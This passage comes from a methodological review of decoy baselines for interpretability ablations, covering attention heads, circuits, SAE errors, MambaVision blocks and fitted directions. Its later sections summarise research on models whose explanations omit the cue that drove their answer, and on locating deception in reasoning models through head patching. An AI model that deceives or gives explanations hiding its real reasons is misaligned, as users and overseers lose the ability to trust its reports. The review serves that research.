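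A large target can also leave too few other components for a decoy of the same size. In the direct run of Qwen3-8B on LogiQA, 100 features were active, of which an average of 61 were shared. That left only 39 as possible decoys, too few for a decoy of 61 different features. The same shortage appears in the averages for 12 of the study's 20 combinations of model and dataset.

Including features from the reasoning run enlarges the pool but does not solve the problem, because those features are inactive in the direct run. Their coefficients are already zero, so removing them should change nothing. Removing a decoy made up half of such features disturbs the network much less than removing the target. The researchers checked their code by removing only these inactive features, and the average drop still ranged from 0.008 to 0.096, so the procedure itself may have had a small effect.

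Norm matching could correct for the smaller disturbance only if the remaining features are strong enough. Removing the 61 or so most active features from Qwen3-8B reduced the probability by 0.68, barely more than removing the shared ones. Wang and colleagues infer that the shared features are almost as influential as the strongest ones, although nobody selected them for strength. Another explanation is that the two sets mostly overlap. If so, the 39 leftover features are mostly weak, and even together they may not reach the target's norm. The experiment then cannot separate the effect of being shared from that of being strong.

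### Five heads against a thousand random sets

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) has the clearest use of random and layer-matched decoys for attention heads. The experiment tested GPT-2 small on a simple copying task. Each input contained four common words and a full stop, then repeated the first three words, and the correct continuation was the fourth.

1. Huang generated 200 inputs and split them into a discovery set and a held-out set of 100 each.
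2. On the discovery set, Huang set each of the 144 heads to zero in turn and recorded the average fall in the log-probability of the correct word.
3. The five heads with the largest falls became the target.
4. Huang measured the average effect of these five heads on the held-out set.
5. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from all 144, and 1,000 layer-matched sets that contained none of the target heads.

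Huang used log-probability because GPT-2 small solved 99.5% of the inputs, so a head could make the model much less confident without changing its accuracy. The table gives the results in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm, along with the range of the middle 90% of the decoys. Huang repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller, 72-head relative of GPT-2.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
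| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Layer-matched heads | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Rank correlation between discovery and held-out effects | 0.974 | 0.957 |

A fall of 0.412 nats means the probability of the correct word dropped to about 66% of its original value. No decoy set in either family had an effect as large as the target's, so *p* was 1/1,001, or about 0.001, in every comparison. A larger run on GPT-2 small with 500 inputs gave the same p-values. Each set's effect is an average over single-head ablations. Huang computed the decoys' results by drawing from the 144 effects already measured, so the experiment does not show what removing five heads together would do.

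### A hook in the wrong place

Huang first checked existing code for head ablation and found that it did not ablate heads. Such code uses a hook, a function that intercepts activations while the network runs. In GPT-2, each head in a layer produces its own vector. The attention block joins the twelve vectors end to end and multiplies the result by a matrix, which mixes them into a single output.

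The hook has to set one head's part to zero before this multiplication. The existing code zeroed a slice of the output afterwards, when every slice already contained contributions from all twelve heads. It therefore removed some of every head's contribution and left most of the intended head's in place.

On the copying task, the effects measured with the misplaced hook correlated at 0.057 with the correct ones, and the top five heads under the two methods did not overlap. On DistilGPT2 the correlation was 0.001, again with no overlap.

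Comparing the target with random heads would probably not have revealed the mistake, because the code would have treated target and decoys alike. Huang did not run that comparison with the misplaced hook. Some slices of the output presumably matter more than others in any sample of inputs, so the top five slices would probably have beaten random slices on held-out data too. Huang instead tested the code directly and confirmed that the corrected hook set exactly the requested values to zero, left all others unchanged, and had no effect after it was removed.

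### Why the selected heads were almost certain to win

Huang chose the five heads because they had the largest effects, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on the held-out data. If the same five heads rank highest there too, no other group of five can have a higher average effect. The target group then ranks first among all 481,008,528 possible groups, and a test with 1,000 random draws will almost certainly give *p* = 0.001.

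If a head's effect depended only on the length of its output vector and not on what it computed, the heads with the longest vectors would have the largest effects in both halves of the data. The ranking would be stable, and the selected heads would beat the random ones just as clearly. Huang's p-value is therefore not evidence that the effects depend on what the heads compute. Huang claims only that the heads have a repeatable effect larger than that of arbitrary heads. A further test of task specificity gave no clear result on GPT-2 small.

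Still, the experiment rules out luck in the discovery set as the reason the five heads ranked highest. If all 144 heads had the same true effect and the differences were noise, the selected five would have looked average on new inputs. But the rank correlation already makes luck unlikely, so the random decoys add little evidence against it.

Four of the five selected heads are in the first two layers, where damage could disrupt all later computation. The layer-matched decoys, which are other heads in the same layers, had an average effect of only 0.051 nats, so position alone cannot explain most of the selected heads' effect of 0.412 nats. That effect could still arise because the selected heads are unusually active for their layers.

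Apart from any p-value, the effect sizes also show that the total effect is concentrated in a few heads, which the stable ranking alone would not have revealed. The random sets average 0.029 nats per head, which implies a total of about 4.2 nats across all 144 heads. The five selected heads account for 2.06 nats, or roughly half.

Decoys are a harder test when researchers select the target by some property other than its ablation effect, because a component with that property need not affect the model's predictions. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (Liu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests components that were more active on texts with more of a story. The researchers ablated these components and measured whether the model's predictions got worse mainly on story-like texts. For 2,534 selected neurons in GPT-2 small, the correlation between a text's narrative score and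 how much the predictions worsened was 0.84, against −0.04 for random neurons. For the two selected attention heads, it was −0.01, against 0.06 for random heads, so those heads did no better than the decoys.

### Random circuits as decoys

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) had earlier turned comparisons of this kind into formal tests for whole circuits. It defines circuits by their edges, the connections between attention heads and MLPs.

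One method builds decoy circuits from complete paths, because a random selection of edges would often contain dead ends. A random walk starts at the input and follows edges until it reaches the output. The method adds these paths to an empty circuit until it has the required number of edges. The resulting decoy could carry information, but it is not matched to the target on layers, activation or norm.

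They use these random circuits in two tests:

- **Sufficiency.** Keep only the target circuit, ablate everything else, and measure how closely the result matches the full model's performance. Do the same for each random circuit. The target passes if it probably matches the model better than at least 90% of random circuits would.
- **Partial necessity.** Ablate the circuit and keep everything else. The target passes if removing it probably does more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits would.

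Both tests use 100 random circuits and a binomial test at the 5% level, so the target must beat at least 96 of the 100. A pass is evidence of where the target ranks among random circuits. This inference is valid because the researchers draw those circuits at random, and the target itself need not be a random draw. However, a pass does not give the probability that a circuit with no special role would rank so high.

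Shi and colleagues applied the tests to four published circuits in trained models. Besides the indirect-object circuit, these were:

- an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text
- a greater-than circuit, which completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year
- a docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in the description of a Python function

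In the sufficiency test, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits did better than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges. The other two circuits did better than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

A very large random circuit will often contain the entire target, and it should then perform about as well. Shi and colleagues therefore note that if a fraction η of the random circuits contain the target, the target can be expected to beat at most a fraction 1 − η of them, and the test should not require more. They also suggest a stricter standard. If a circuit is the only part of the model that performs the task, a random circuit should match its performance only when it contains that circuit. By this standard, the induction circuit came closer to the ideal than the docstring circuit.

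### The docstring circuit and the choice of pool

For partial necessity, Shi and colleagues drew random circuits of the target's size from two pools, one containing every edge in the model and the other only edges outside the target.

| Decoy pool | Induction | Indirect object | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges outside the target | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| All edges in the model | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

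Removing the docstring circuit did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit when the random circuit's edges came from outside the docstring circuit, but not when they came from the whole model. The docstring circuit and the task were the same in both comparisons.

Shi and colleagues suggest that if every edge in a circuit is essential, breaking any one ruins performance, so breaking a random circuit that includes a few of them does as much harm as breaking the whole target. The docstring circuit comes from a small model with four layers and no MLPs, so random paths may cross it often. On this account, the circuit fails the test because its parts depend on each other, as one would expect of a real circuit.

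Drawing decoys from edges outside the target tests whether the target matters more than the rest of the model, while drawing them from the whole model tests whether a random cut of the same size would do as much damage. Reporting only one comparison can mislead readers about the other.

Shi and colleagues also tested larger decoys, and found that removing every edge in the model did less damage than removing only the indirect-object or greater-than circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, but not when they used zeros. Replacing all activations amounts to running the model on the other prompt, whereas replacing some of them gives later layers a mixture of activations from two prompts. This mixture may be more disruptive, which would make the result an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit's quality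 can't be judged only by the damage from removing it.

### Added edges as decoys

A circuit can contain edges that it does not need. Finding them requires a standard for how much the result changes when a researcher removes an irrelevant edge, but the irrelevant edges are exactly what the researcher is trying to identify. The minimality test creates some:

1. Add a random path to the circuit that includes at least one new edge.
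2. Remove one of the new edges and record how much the circuit's score changes.
3. Repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times to obtain a reference distribution.
4. Remove each of the circuit's original edges in turn and compare the change with that distribution.

The test assumes that an original edge matters more than 90% of the added ones do, and it labels the edge unnecessary only if the data contradict this. Correcting for the number of edges tested makes that label even less likely. A circuit can therefore pass because its edges matter or because the evidence against them is too weak.

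Using these decoys assumes that the added paths are irrelevant, which may be wrong if the circuit is incomplete. The indirect-object circuit retained 87% of the model's performance, so some edges outside it probably contribute to the task. If such edges enter the reference distribution, they raise the standard, and the test may label useful edges unnecessary.

As a positive control, Shi and colleagues used two synthetic circuits that a compiler had written into transformers, so the correct edges were known. Both passed, as did the induction circuit, but the indirect-object and greater-than circuits did not. Further tests supported the two failures, since removing about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges, or about half of the greater-than circuit's, made little difference to how well the circuit matched the model.

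The paper is inconsistent about the docstring circuit. The main text lists it as minimal, but the appendix states that only the induction and synthetic circuits passed and that fewer than half of the docstring edges stood out from the added ones. Even the main text says that a few edges can be removed without harm, explaining that the added edges had effects so close to zero that even a trivial effect could exceed them.

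### The smallest possible p-value

As in the California study, strict matching raises the lowest attainable p-value. A researcher who ranks one head of GPT-2 small against the other 11 in its layer cannot obtain a p-value below 1/12, or 0.083. Ranking the head among all 144 lowers the limit to 1/144, or 0.007, but the heads are no longer matched on layer.

A p-value of 0.007, the smallest that a rank among 144 heads can give, is still too large if the researcher tests every head. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each head would need a p-value below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035.

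Sets of components allow much lower p-values because even a few components can be combined in many ways. A layer of 12 heads has 66 pairs. Three of Huang's five heads are in layer 0, one is in layer 1, and one is in the last layer. Excluding these target heads, there are 84 ways to choose three of the nine heads left in layer 0, and 11 ways to choose one head in each of the other two layers. That gives 84 × 11 × 11 = 10,164 layer-matched decoys and a lowest possible p-value of about 0.0001.

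All 10,164 sets are combinations of the same 31 heads. If one of those heads had an unusual effect by accident, that head would appear in hundreds or thousands of the decoys. Drawing more sets gives a more precise ranking among these combinations, but no information about heads outside the 31.

The binomial tests of Shi and colleagues can also give very low *p*-values. If a target beats all 100 random circuits, *p* = 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.00003, whereas ranking it among the same circuits would give *p* = 1/101. These values don't conflict, because the lower one is evidence that the target would beat more than 90% of all random circuits, which is a weaker claim than coming first.

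### Target components in the decoy pool

If a researcher draws decoys from the whole network, some of them will contain parts of the target. For a target of *k* components in a pool of *N*, a random decoy of the same size contains an average of *k*²/*N* target components, so the target's average share of the decoy is the same as its share of the pool.

| Target | Size of target and pool | Average number of target components in a decoy | Share of the decoy |
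|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's selected heads | 5 of 144 | 0.17 | 3.5% |
| Narrative neurons in GPT-2 small (Liu and colleagues) | 2,534 of about 36,900 | About 175 | 6.9% |
| Indirect-object circuit | 26 of 144 | 4.7 | 18% |
| Shared features in Qwen3-8B on LogiQA (Wang and colleagues) | 61 of 100 | 37 | 61% |

Only about one in 300 random sets of 26 heads would avoid the indirect-object circuit completely. If removing a few of the circuit's heads is almost as harmful as removing all of them, as Shi and colleagues suspect for the docstring circuit, most decoys would do nearly as much damage as the target.

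Studies differ on whether they exclude the target components from the pool of possible decoys. Liu and colleagues state that they left the target in the pool. Huang left it in for the random sets but removed it for the layer-matched ones. Zhou specifies non-target neurons only for the activation-matched family. The choice hardly matters for Zhou's random sets, because the 11 layers that contain the fear neurons have about 200,000 neurons, and a random set of 256 from those layers would include 0.3 target neurons on average.

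Even a small overlap between the decoys and the target can change the decoys' average effect when a few components have very large effects. In Huang's experiment, 16% of random sets should contain at least one of the five selected heads. Without those heads, the average random effect would fall from 0.029 to about 0.015 nats. On DistilGPT2, it would fall from 0.080 to about 0.042 nats. This could explain why random heads had a larger average effect than layer-matched ones on DistilGPT2, because only the random pool included the target.

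Overlap between the decoys and the target usually makes the target look less special, but how much less depends on the model. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues kept only the shared features and measured how much of the answer's original probability this restored, where 1 means all of it. They did the same with random sets drawn from all active features, including the shared ones. On LogiQA, random sets restored 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B, almost as much as the shared features at 1.02. In Qwen3-8B, random sets restored only 0.08, while the shared features restored 1.15. The results differed this much even though shared features made up most of a typical random set in both models, about 75% in Llama and 61% in Qwen.

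Removing the target from the pool has a cost too, because it makes false alarms more likely. Suppose that the effects of the 144 heads are independent draws from one normal distribution with variance σ², and that a researcher picks 26 of them without looking at their effects. The difference between the target's average and the average of the other 118 heads has variance

σ² × (1/26 + 1/118).

The average of 26 decoys drawn from those 118 heads varies around the same centre with variance

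σ² × (1/26 − 1/118),

because each decoy is itself part of the pool. The target's standard deviation is therefore 25% larger than the decoys'. A target with nothing special about it would exceed the decoys' 95th percentile about 9% of the time instead of 5%. If the target stays in the pool, the two variances are equal and the rate is 5%. For a target of only five heads, removing it raises the rate to less than 6%.

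It therefore makes sense to remove a small target from the pool, since this avoids most of the overlap and adds few false alarms. For a target that makes up a fifth of the pool, neither removing nor keeping it is satisfactory, but reporting both comparisons, as Shi and colleagues did, at least shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice. When the target includes more than half of the pool, as the shared features often do, too few other components remain to build a decoy of the same size.

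## Altered perturbations and random directions as decoys

Decoys made from other components are scarce when the target is large, and they are never in exactly the same place as the target. Researchers can avoid both problems by intervening on the target itself and changing only the vector that the intervention adds, since there are practically unlimited vectors to choose from.

### Shuffling the perturbation

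In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) used such decoys to measure how much of the damage from ablating a block depends on what the block computed. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers whose later layers contain both attention blocks and Mamba blocks. Mamba blocks go through the pieces of an image in sequence and keep a running summary.

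Let *x* be a block's output and *x̄* its average over a set of reference images. Mean ablation replaces *x* with *x̄*, which is the same as adding the perturbation Δ = *x̄* − *x* to the residual stream. The shuffled decoy keeps *x* and adds the entries of Δ in a random order that is the same for every image. The sign-flip decoy keeps each entry of Δ in its channel (its position in the vector) but gives it a random sign. Both decoys have the same length as Δ.

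For example, suppose that Δ has four channels and that a later layer depends on the first channel minus the fourth:

| Perturbation | Vector | Length | Change in first minus fourth channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | (3, 1, −1, −5) | 6 | 8 |
| Shuffled | (1, −5, 3, −1) | 6 | 2 |
| Sign-flipped | (3, −1, −1, 5) | 6 | −2 |

If the damage depends only on the size and location of the perturbation, all three should cause about the same amount. If the later layer depends on this particular difference between channels, the real perturbation should cause the most damage.

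Kousar and Zia define the content effect of a block as

*C* = 100 × E[ *c*<sub>decoy</sub> − *c*<sub>real</sub> ],

where *c* is 1 if the network classifies an image correctly under the intervention and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over images. *C* is therefore the damage from the real ablation minus the damage from the decoy, in percentage points. If the ablation lowers accuracy by 3 points and the decoy lowers it by 1, *C* is 2.

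### Nearly equal damage in MambaVision

Kousar and Zia ran the comparison on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In MambaVision-T, the smallest of the three models, they ablated each of 12 blocks in turn. Ablating the first attention block reduced accuracy the most, by 1.13 points, so in an ordinary ablation study it would count as the most important of the 12. But shuffled perturbations of the same size at the same place reduced accuracy by 1.29 points on average.

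Across the 12 blocks, the average content effect was −0.016 points. Kousar and Zia checked whether this was close enough to zero with an equivalence test, as Hartman and Hidalgo proposed for placebo tests. The test assumes that the effect is at least as large as a chosen margin unless the data show otherwise. Kousar and Zia set the margin at ±0.10 points after a pilot study but before the main runs, partly because two shuffles of the same perturbation often differ by more than that. The 90% interval for the average, −0.044 to 0.016, is well inside the margin.

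This result applies only to the average, in which positive and negative effects cancel. The 95% interval for the first attention block runs from −0.31 to 0.00, so the data do not establish equivalence for that block. The same averaging would make DeiT-Small, an image classifier with only attention layers, look almost equivalent too, because its average content effect was −0.11 even though the effect in one layer reached −8.7.

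Whether the ablation and the decoy do nearly equal damage also depends on the images and the measure. When Kousar and Zia added random noise to the images, ablating the first Mamba block did 4.1 points more damage than the decoy. On clean images, they found significant differences in nearly every block when they measured the log-probability of the correct class instead of accuracy. But the rank of the correct class among all 1,000 hardly differed, so they attribute the differences in log-probability to shifts in the model's confidence.

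Even when the real ablation and the decoy do equal damage, the causes can differ. Mean ablation deletes the information in *x*, whereas the decoy keeps *x* and adds a scrambled signal to it. In Li and Janson's terms, the ablation mostly causes deletion and the decoy causes only spoofing. Losing useful information could happen to do as much damage as adding noise. However, the two kinds of damage have a rank correlation of 0.83 across blocks, which supports Kousar and Zia's explanation. The location of the ablation clearly matters as well. Ablating one attention block and one Mamba block did 0.58 and 0.08 points of damage, respectively, although the two ablations were about equally large relative to the residual stream.

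### Comparing models that suffer different amounts of damage

A decoy that always did as much damage as the real ablation would be useless. Kousar and Zia therefore also tested two models without Mamba blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. Swin-T processes images in stages of decreasing resolution, as MambaVision does. In both models, some ablations did more damage than their decoys, by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and 1.0 in Swin-T.

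MambaVision's smaller content effects could simply reflect the small amount of damage that its ablations do. A block that costs 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1 point. Kousar and Zia therefore also calculated a content share,

*R* = √( Σ max(*C<sub>b</sub>*² − *v<sub>b</sub>*, 0) / Σ *d<sub>b</sub>*² ),

where *d<sub>b</sub>* is the damage from ablating block *b* and *v<sub>b</sub>* is the sampling variance of *C<sub>b</sub>*. *R* is 0 if the decoys reproduce the damage in every block and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

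| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Blocks with a significant content effect | Largest content effect, either sign (points) | Content share *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 2 of 12 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 1 of 15 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

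By this measure, MambaVision resembles Swin-T. Kousar and Zia therefore conclude that MambaVision is unusually robust to losing a single block, and do not claim that its blocks lack content effects found in other models.

DeiT-Small still stands out, but mostly because of its first layer. *R* squares the content effects, so a decoy that does too much damage raises it just as much as one that does too little. Recalculating *R* from the published figures without the first layer lowers it from 0.91 to about 0.46, close to the value for MambaVision-S.

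### A decoy that does more damage than the ablation

In that first layer, the real ablation lowered performance by 1.4 points and the shuffled decoy lowered it by 10.1, probably because the decoy matches the overall size of the perturbation but not its size in each channel. A change of 5 is ordinary in a channel that usually varies by 10, but extreme in one that usually varies by 0.1. Shuffling can move large entries into channels that usually vary little, which may disrupt later layers.

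The sign-flip decoy avoids this problem because it keeps every entry in its own channel. In MambaVision-T it gave almost the same results as shuffling, with an average content effect of −0.005 points. Shuffling was still somewhat harsher in four of the five blocks where a few channels dominated the perturbation, as this explanation predicts.

Kousar and Zia also tried resample ablation, using outputs from other images. It ranked the blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did, but did 0.18 points more damage on average. We would expect more damage because the perturbation is larger. If a channel's output has variance σ² across images, its deviation from the mean also has variance σ², but the difference between two independent outputs has variance 2σ². The perturbation is therefore about √2 times as long, so resample ablation is not a size-matched decoy. The result shows only that real activations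 from the wrong image do the most damage in the same blocks as mean ablation.

Kousar and Zia report these two checks only for MambaVision-T, so the checks cannot show what happened in DeiT-Small. Running the sign-flip decoy on the first layer would test this directly. If the damage fell from 10.1 to near 1.4, large values in quiet channels would explain most of the discrepancy.

The positive content effects in DeiT-Small are better supported. Ablating the second layer reduced performance by 9.7 points, compared with 5.4 for the decoy. If shuffling is too harsh there as well, a gentler decoy would widen this gap.

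### One permutation or ten

A single permutation can give a misleading estimate. When Kousar and Zia used one permutation, three blocks in MambaVision-B seemed to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points. With ten permutations, the estimates fell to between 0.00 and 0.09, and none remained significant. In Swin-T's first block, the estimate fell from 1.65 points to 0.32.

Even ten permutations are probably too few for that Swin-T block. The damage varied between shuffles with a standard deviation of 1.32 points, so the average of ten has a standard error of 1.32/√10, or 0.42, which is larger than the estimated effect. Kousar and Zia nevertheless list the effect as significant, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.57, because they calculated the interval by resampling images while keeping the same ten shuffles.

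The interval is evidence that the difference would recur on new images with the same ten shuffles, but not that it would recur with ten new shuffles. Goeman and Bühlmann drew a similar distinction between new subjects and new genes. The real ablation caused a drop of 6.65 points and the decoys caused an average drop of 6.33, so the real drop is only a quarter of a standard deviation above the decoys' average. In DeiT-Small's second layer, the real drop is more than 14 standard deviations above the decoys' average.

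### Decoys for groups of blocks

Removing several blocks at once gives a very different result from removing them one at a time. The table shows how much accuracy MambaVision-T lost when Kousar and Zia perturbed all the blocks of one type together.

| | Six attention blocks | Six Mamba blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the six separate ablations | 2.96 | 1.06 |
| All six ablated together | 20.58 | 3.90 |
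| Decoy with a different shuffle in each block | 4.22 | 1.27 |
| Decoy with the same shuffle throughout a stage | 7.81 | 1.80 |

The first group decoy does not match the combined size of the real perturbations. Perturbations that point in similar directions add up to a longer vector, and shuffling each one differently usually makes them almost perpendicular. The second decoy uses the same shuffle throughout a stage, which preserves the angles between them. This is why the second decoy did more damage, and it is the fairer comparison.

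The content effect was still 12.8 points for the attention blocks and 2.1 for the Mamba blocks when compared with that decoy. A plausible explanation is that blocks of the same type can take over each other's function, as some heads in GPT-2 small do. A small content effect for a single block is therefore weak evidence that the block computes nothing useful.

However, the group decoys do not match the disturbance that the real ablation causes at the end of the network. After the last block, ablating the attention blocks had displaced the residual stream by 0.47 of its length, while the shared-shuffle decoy had displaced it by 0.29. Kousar and Zia argue that the network amplifies the loss of content more than it amplifies scrambled signals. If so, the extra displacement is part of the content effect, and matching it would remove some of what they want to measure.

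For pairs of blocks, the evidence for a content effect is weaker. Kousar and Zia selected the four pairs of attention blocks for which the effect of removing both blocks most exceeded the sum of the effects of removing each one separately. With a shared shuffle, the decoys reproduced most of this excess in three of the four pairs.

### Random directions

Many experiments intervene on a direction in activation space, for instance by erasing an activation's component along it. The simplest decoy is an isotropic random direction, which is equally likely to point anywhere. To make one, researchers draw every coordinate from the same normal distribution and rescale the vector to length 1.

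Such a direction is usually a poor match because activations vary mostly along a few directions. Suppose that activations have 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 100 along ten directions and a variance of 1 along the other 990. The expected variance along an isotropic direction is the average,

(10 × 100 + 990 × 1) / 1,000 ≈ 2.

If the activations have a mean of zero, erasing the component along the decoy direction typically removes a vector of length √2, or about 1.4. Erasing one of the ten main directions removes a vector of length 10. A target along one of them would therefore easily beat the decoy, whatever the target represents.

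Rescaling the edits to equal length does not fully solve the problem. On average, only 1% of a random isotropic vector's squared length lies in the ten main directions out of 1,000, and later layers may be much less sensitive to the other 990.

A covariance-matched direction is drawn from a normal distribution with the same variances and correlations as the activations. In the example, the ten main directions contain about half of its squared length. The variance along it is typically about 50, so erasing it removes a vector of length about 7. This decoy is much harder to beat, but it can be too strong for a target along a direction of moderate variance.

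### Errors of sparse autoencoders

The choice of random baseline changed how researchers interpreted a well-known result about sparse autoencoders. When researchers replace an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, the model's predictions usually get worse. The reconstruction error is a perturbation, and a random perturbation of the same length shows how much worse the predictions should get from its size alone.

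In 2024, Gurnee reported that, depending on the layer, replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) recounts that Gurnee called these errors pathological. The result suggested that autoencoders systematically lose or distort something the model's predictions depend on.

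Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with an improved baseline for the perturbation directions and found that the effect of the errors was no longer pathologically high. Much of the apparent abnormality therefore came from comparing the errors with perturbations to which the model was unusually insensitive. The errors still aren't harmless, because they change the model's predictions by the same amount whatever the baseline.

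*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives further reason to doubt isotropic baselines. It found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to a perturbation towards another activation the model produced than to one in a random direction. The paper also tested synthetic activations built from sparse autoencoder features to match some of the statistical and geometric properties of real ones. These were closer to real activations but still not realistic decoys, because they lacked the surrounding plateaus, regions where small changes have little effect on the output.

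*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* showed that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the reconstruction error vector and over 90% of its norm. An isotropic random vector drawn independently of the activation lacks this relationship. If the error does more harm than such a vector, the reason might be its direction, its dependence on the activation, or both.

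### Directions fitted to shuffled labels

A random direction does not control for the search that produced the target. Zhou controlled for the neuron search by shuffling the emotion labels. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) applied the same idea to directions fitted to labelled data and compared the result with a covariance-matched decoy.

Eftekharizadeh investigated whether a language model's explanation of its own answer uses the information that caused the answer. The experiment added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying an expert had chosen a specific wrong option. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations rarely mentioned the expert. But a model could use the cue while writing an explanation that doesn't mention it, so the text alone cannot show whether the explanation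 used the cue.

For each question, Eftekharizadeh recorded the difference between the model's activations under two cues that named different wrong options, and used these differences to estimate a vector for each option. The cue direction for a pair of options was the difference between their vectors. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted vectors explained about 95% of the variation in activation differences on held-out questions.

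The main intervention erased the component of the activation *h* along the cue direction *v*:

*h* → *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*.

Eftekharizadeh then measured how far the next-token probabilities at the start of the explanation moved towards those under the other cue, on a scale where 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue. Erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B had a tiny effect, 0.0028, but one clearly distinguishable from zero.

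This effect was larger than the covariance-matched decoy's in all three repetitions. Eftekharizadeh made the other decoy by randomly relabelling the options in each training question and then using the same fitting procedure. It reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. A rule fixed in advance required the upper confidence limit for this share to be below 50%, so the cue direction failed this test.

Eftekharizadeh concludes that a control matched only on geometry would have missed the problem. However, erasing the shuffled-label decoy may also remove some information about the cue. Shuffling changes the labels but not the activation differences, so the decoy is still a combination of real differences between cues. Since the option vectors explain about 95% of those differences, most of the decoy probably lies in the same few dimensions as the target.

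The failed test therefore shows that the effect is not specific to the direction fitted for one pair of options. It is weaker evidence that the effect is unrelated to the cue. Eftekharizadeh concedes that the relabelling also changes which pairs of options occur together, and treats the comparison as a stress test. Another useful decoy would be a direction fitted to differences between prompts that vary in an irrelevant detail, such as the expert's profession.

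### Nominal and realised matching

All the directions in this experiment had length 1, but the edits differed in size because erasing a direction removes only the part of the activation that lies along it. If the activation is *h* = (6, 2), erasing the direction (1, 0) removes a vector of length 6, while erasing (0, 1) removes one of length 2.

Eftekharizadeh measured the realised edits, |*h* · *v*|. In Llama-3.2-3B, the covariance-matched decoy received about 1.9 times the target's edit, probably because such a decoy favours directions with high variance. It still had less effect than the cue direction, so edit size does not explain the cue direction's stronger effect. The shuffled-label decoy received between 0.83 and 1.04 times the target's edit, so a larger edit does not explain its strong effect either.

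The imbalance can also favour the target. In Llama-3.2-1B, a fourth model that Eftekharizadeh added later, the cue direction passed the test when the intervention replaced the component along *v* with its value under the other cue instead of erasing it. The edit to the target was about 3 times as large as the edit to the shuffled-label decoy and 12 times as large as the edit to the covariance-matched one. Eftekharizadeh says that this difference in size prevents a clean causal interpretation of the pass.

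This second imbalance is hard to avoid. Researchers fit the cue direction to the differences between prompts with different cues, so changing the cue changes the activation more along that direction than along most others. They could enlarge the decoy's edit to match, but it would then no longer be the change that a new cue causes along the decoy direction. They can at least report the actual size of each edit and the target's effect when its edit is as small as the decoy's.

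Matching can fail in a similar way when the replacement value is wrong. Kousar and Zia also ran MambaVision on larger images. When they recalculated the reference means for these images, they found an average content effect of 0.23 points. When they reused the means from the smaller images, the effect disappeared, although the ablation and decoy perturbations still had equal lengths. They suggest that the wrong means added the same kind of unnatural disturbance to both, which hid the difference between them.

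### Donors from the wrong prompt

In activation patching, the donor is the prompt that supplies the activations. A patch can change the output because the donor contains the relevant information, or because its activations do not fit the prompt being patched. Repeating the patch with a donor that lacks the information separates these explanations. Any change that both donors cause is a generic effect of patching, so the effect of the information is the difference between their results.

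Eftekharizadeh used this comparison to test whether activations from the model's decision carry information about the cue into its explanation. Patching them in changed the explanation's next-token probabilities by 0.194 when the donor contained the original cue and by 0.189 when it contained a different one, so almost the entire change was generic. In a version that compared the cue with a neutral sentence of the same length, the part of the change specific to the cue was −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to 0.022).

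The neutral sentence had to be the same length as the cue so that later tokens kept their positions. An earlier version of the experiment deleted the cue, which shifted all later tokens, and this misalignment alone produced an effect of the expected size.

#### Deceptive and honest donors

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) used wrong donors to study deception in four reasoning models. They placed the models in situations that reward deception, such as the card game Bluff, and looked for the sentence in a model's reasoning after which a deceptive outcome became much more likely. For each such sentence, they found an honest alternative that the model had written after the same text.

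They then copied the outputs of selected attention heads from the honest sentence into the deceptive one and measured how much less likely the deceptive sentence became. They chose the heads using only the card game, selecting between 0.8% and 8.3% of each model's heads. In the other situations, patching these heads lowered the average probability per token of the deceptive sentence by 31% to 77%. Patching an equal number of random heads usually had an effect below 15%.

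The wrong donors were deceptive sentences from unrelated reasoning. In every model, they lowered the probability less than the honest donors did, and Merrill and Srivastava conclude that the effect depends on information from the honest source. But the donors differ in context as well as honesty, because only the honest donor follows the same text as the target sentence.

The honest donor also contains information about a differently worded sentence, which could make the original wording less likely even if honesty played no part. A closer decoy would be another deceptive sentence the model wrote after the same text. If patching from that sentence had little effect, the context or a change of wording alone could not explain the honest donor's larger effect.

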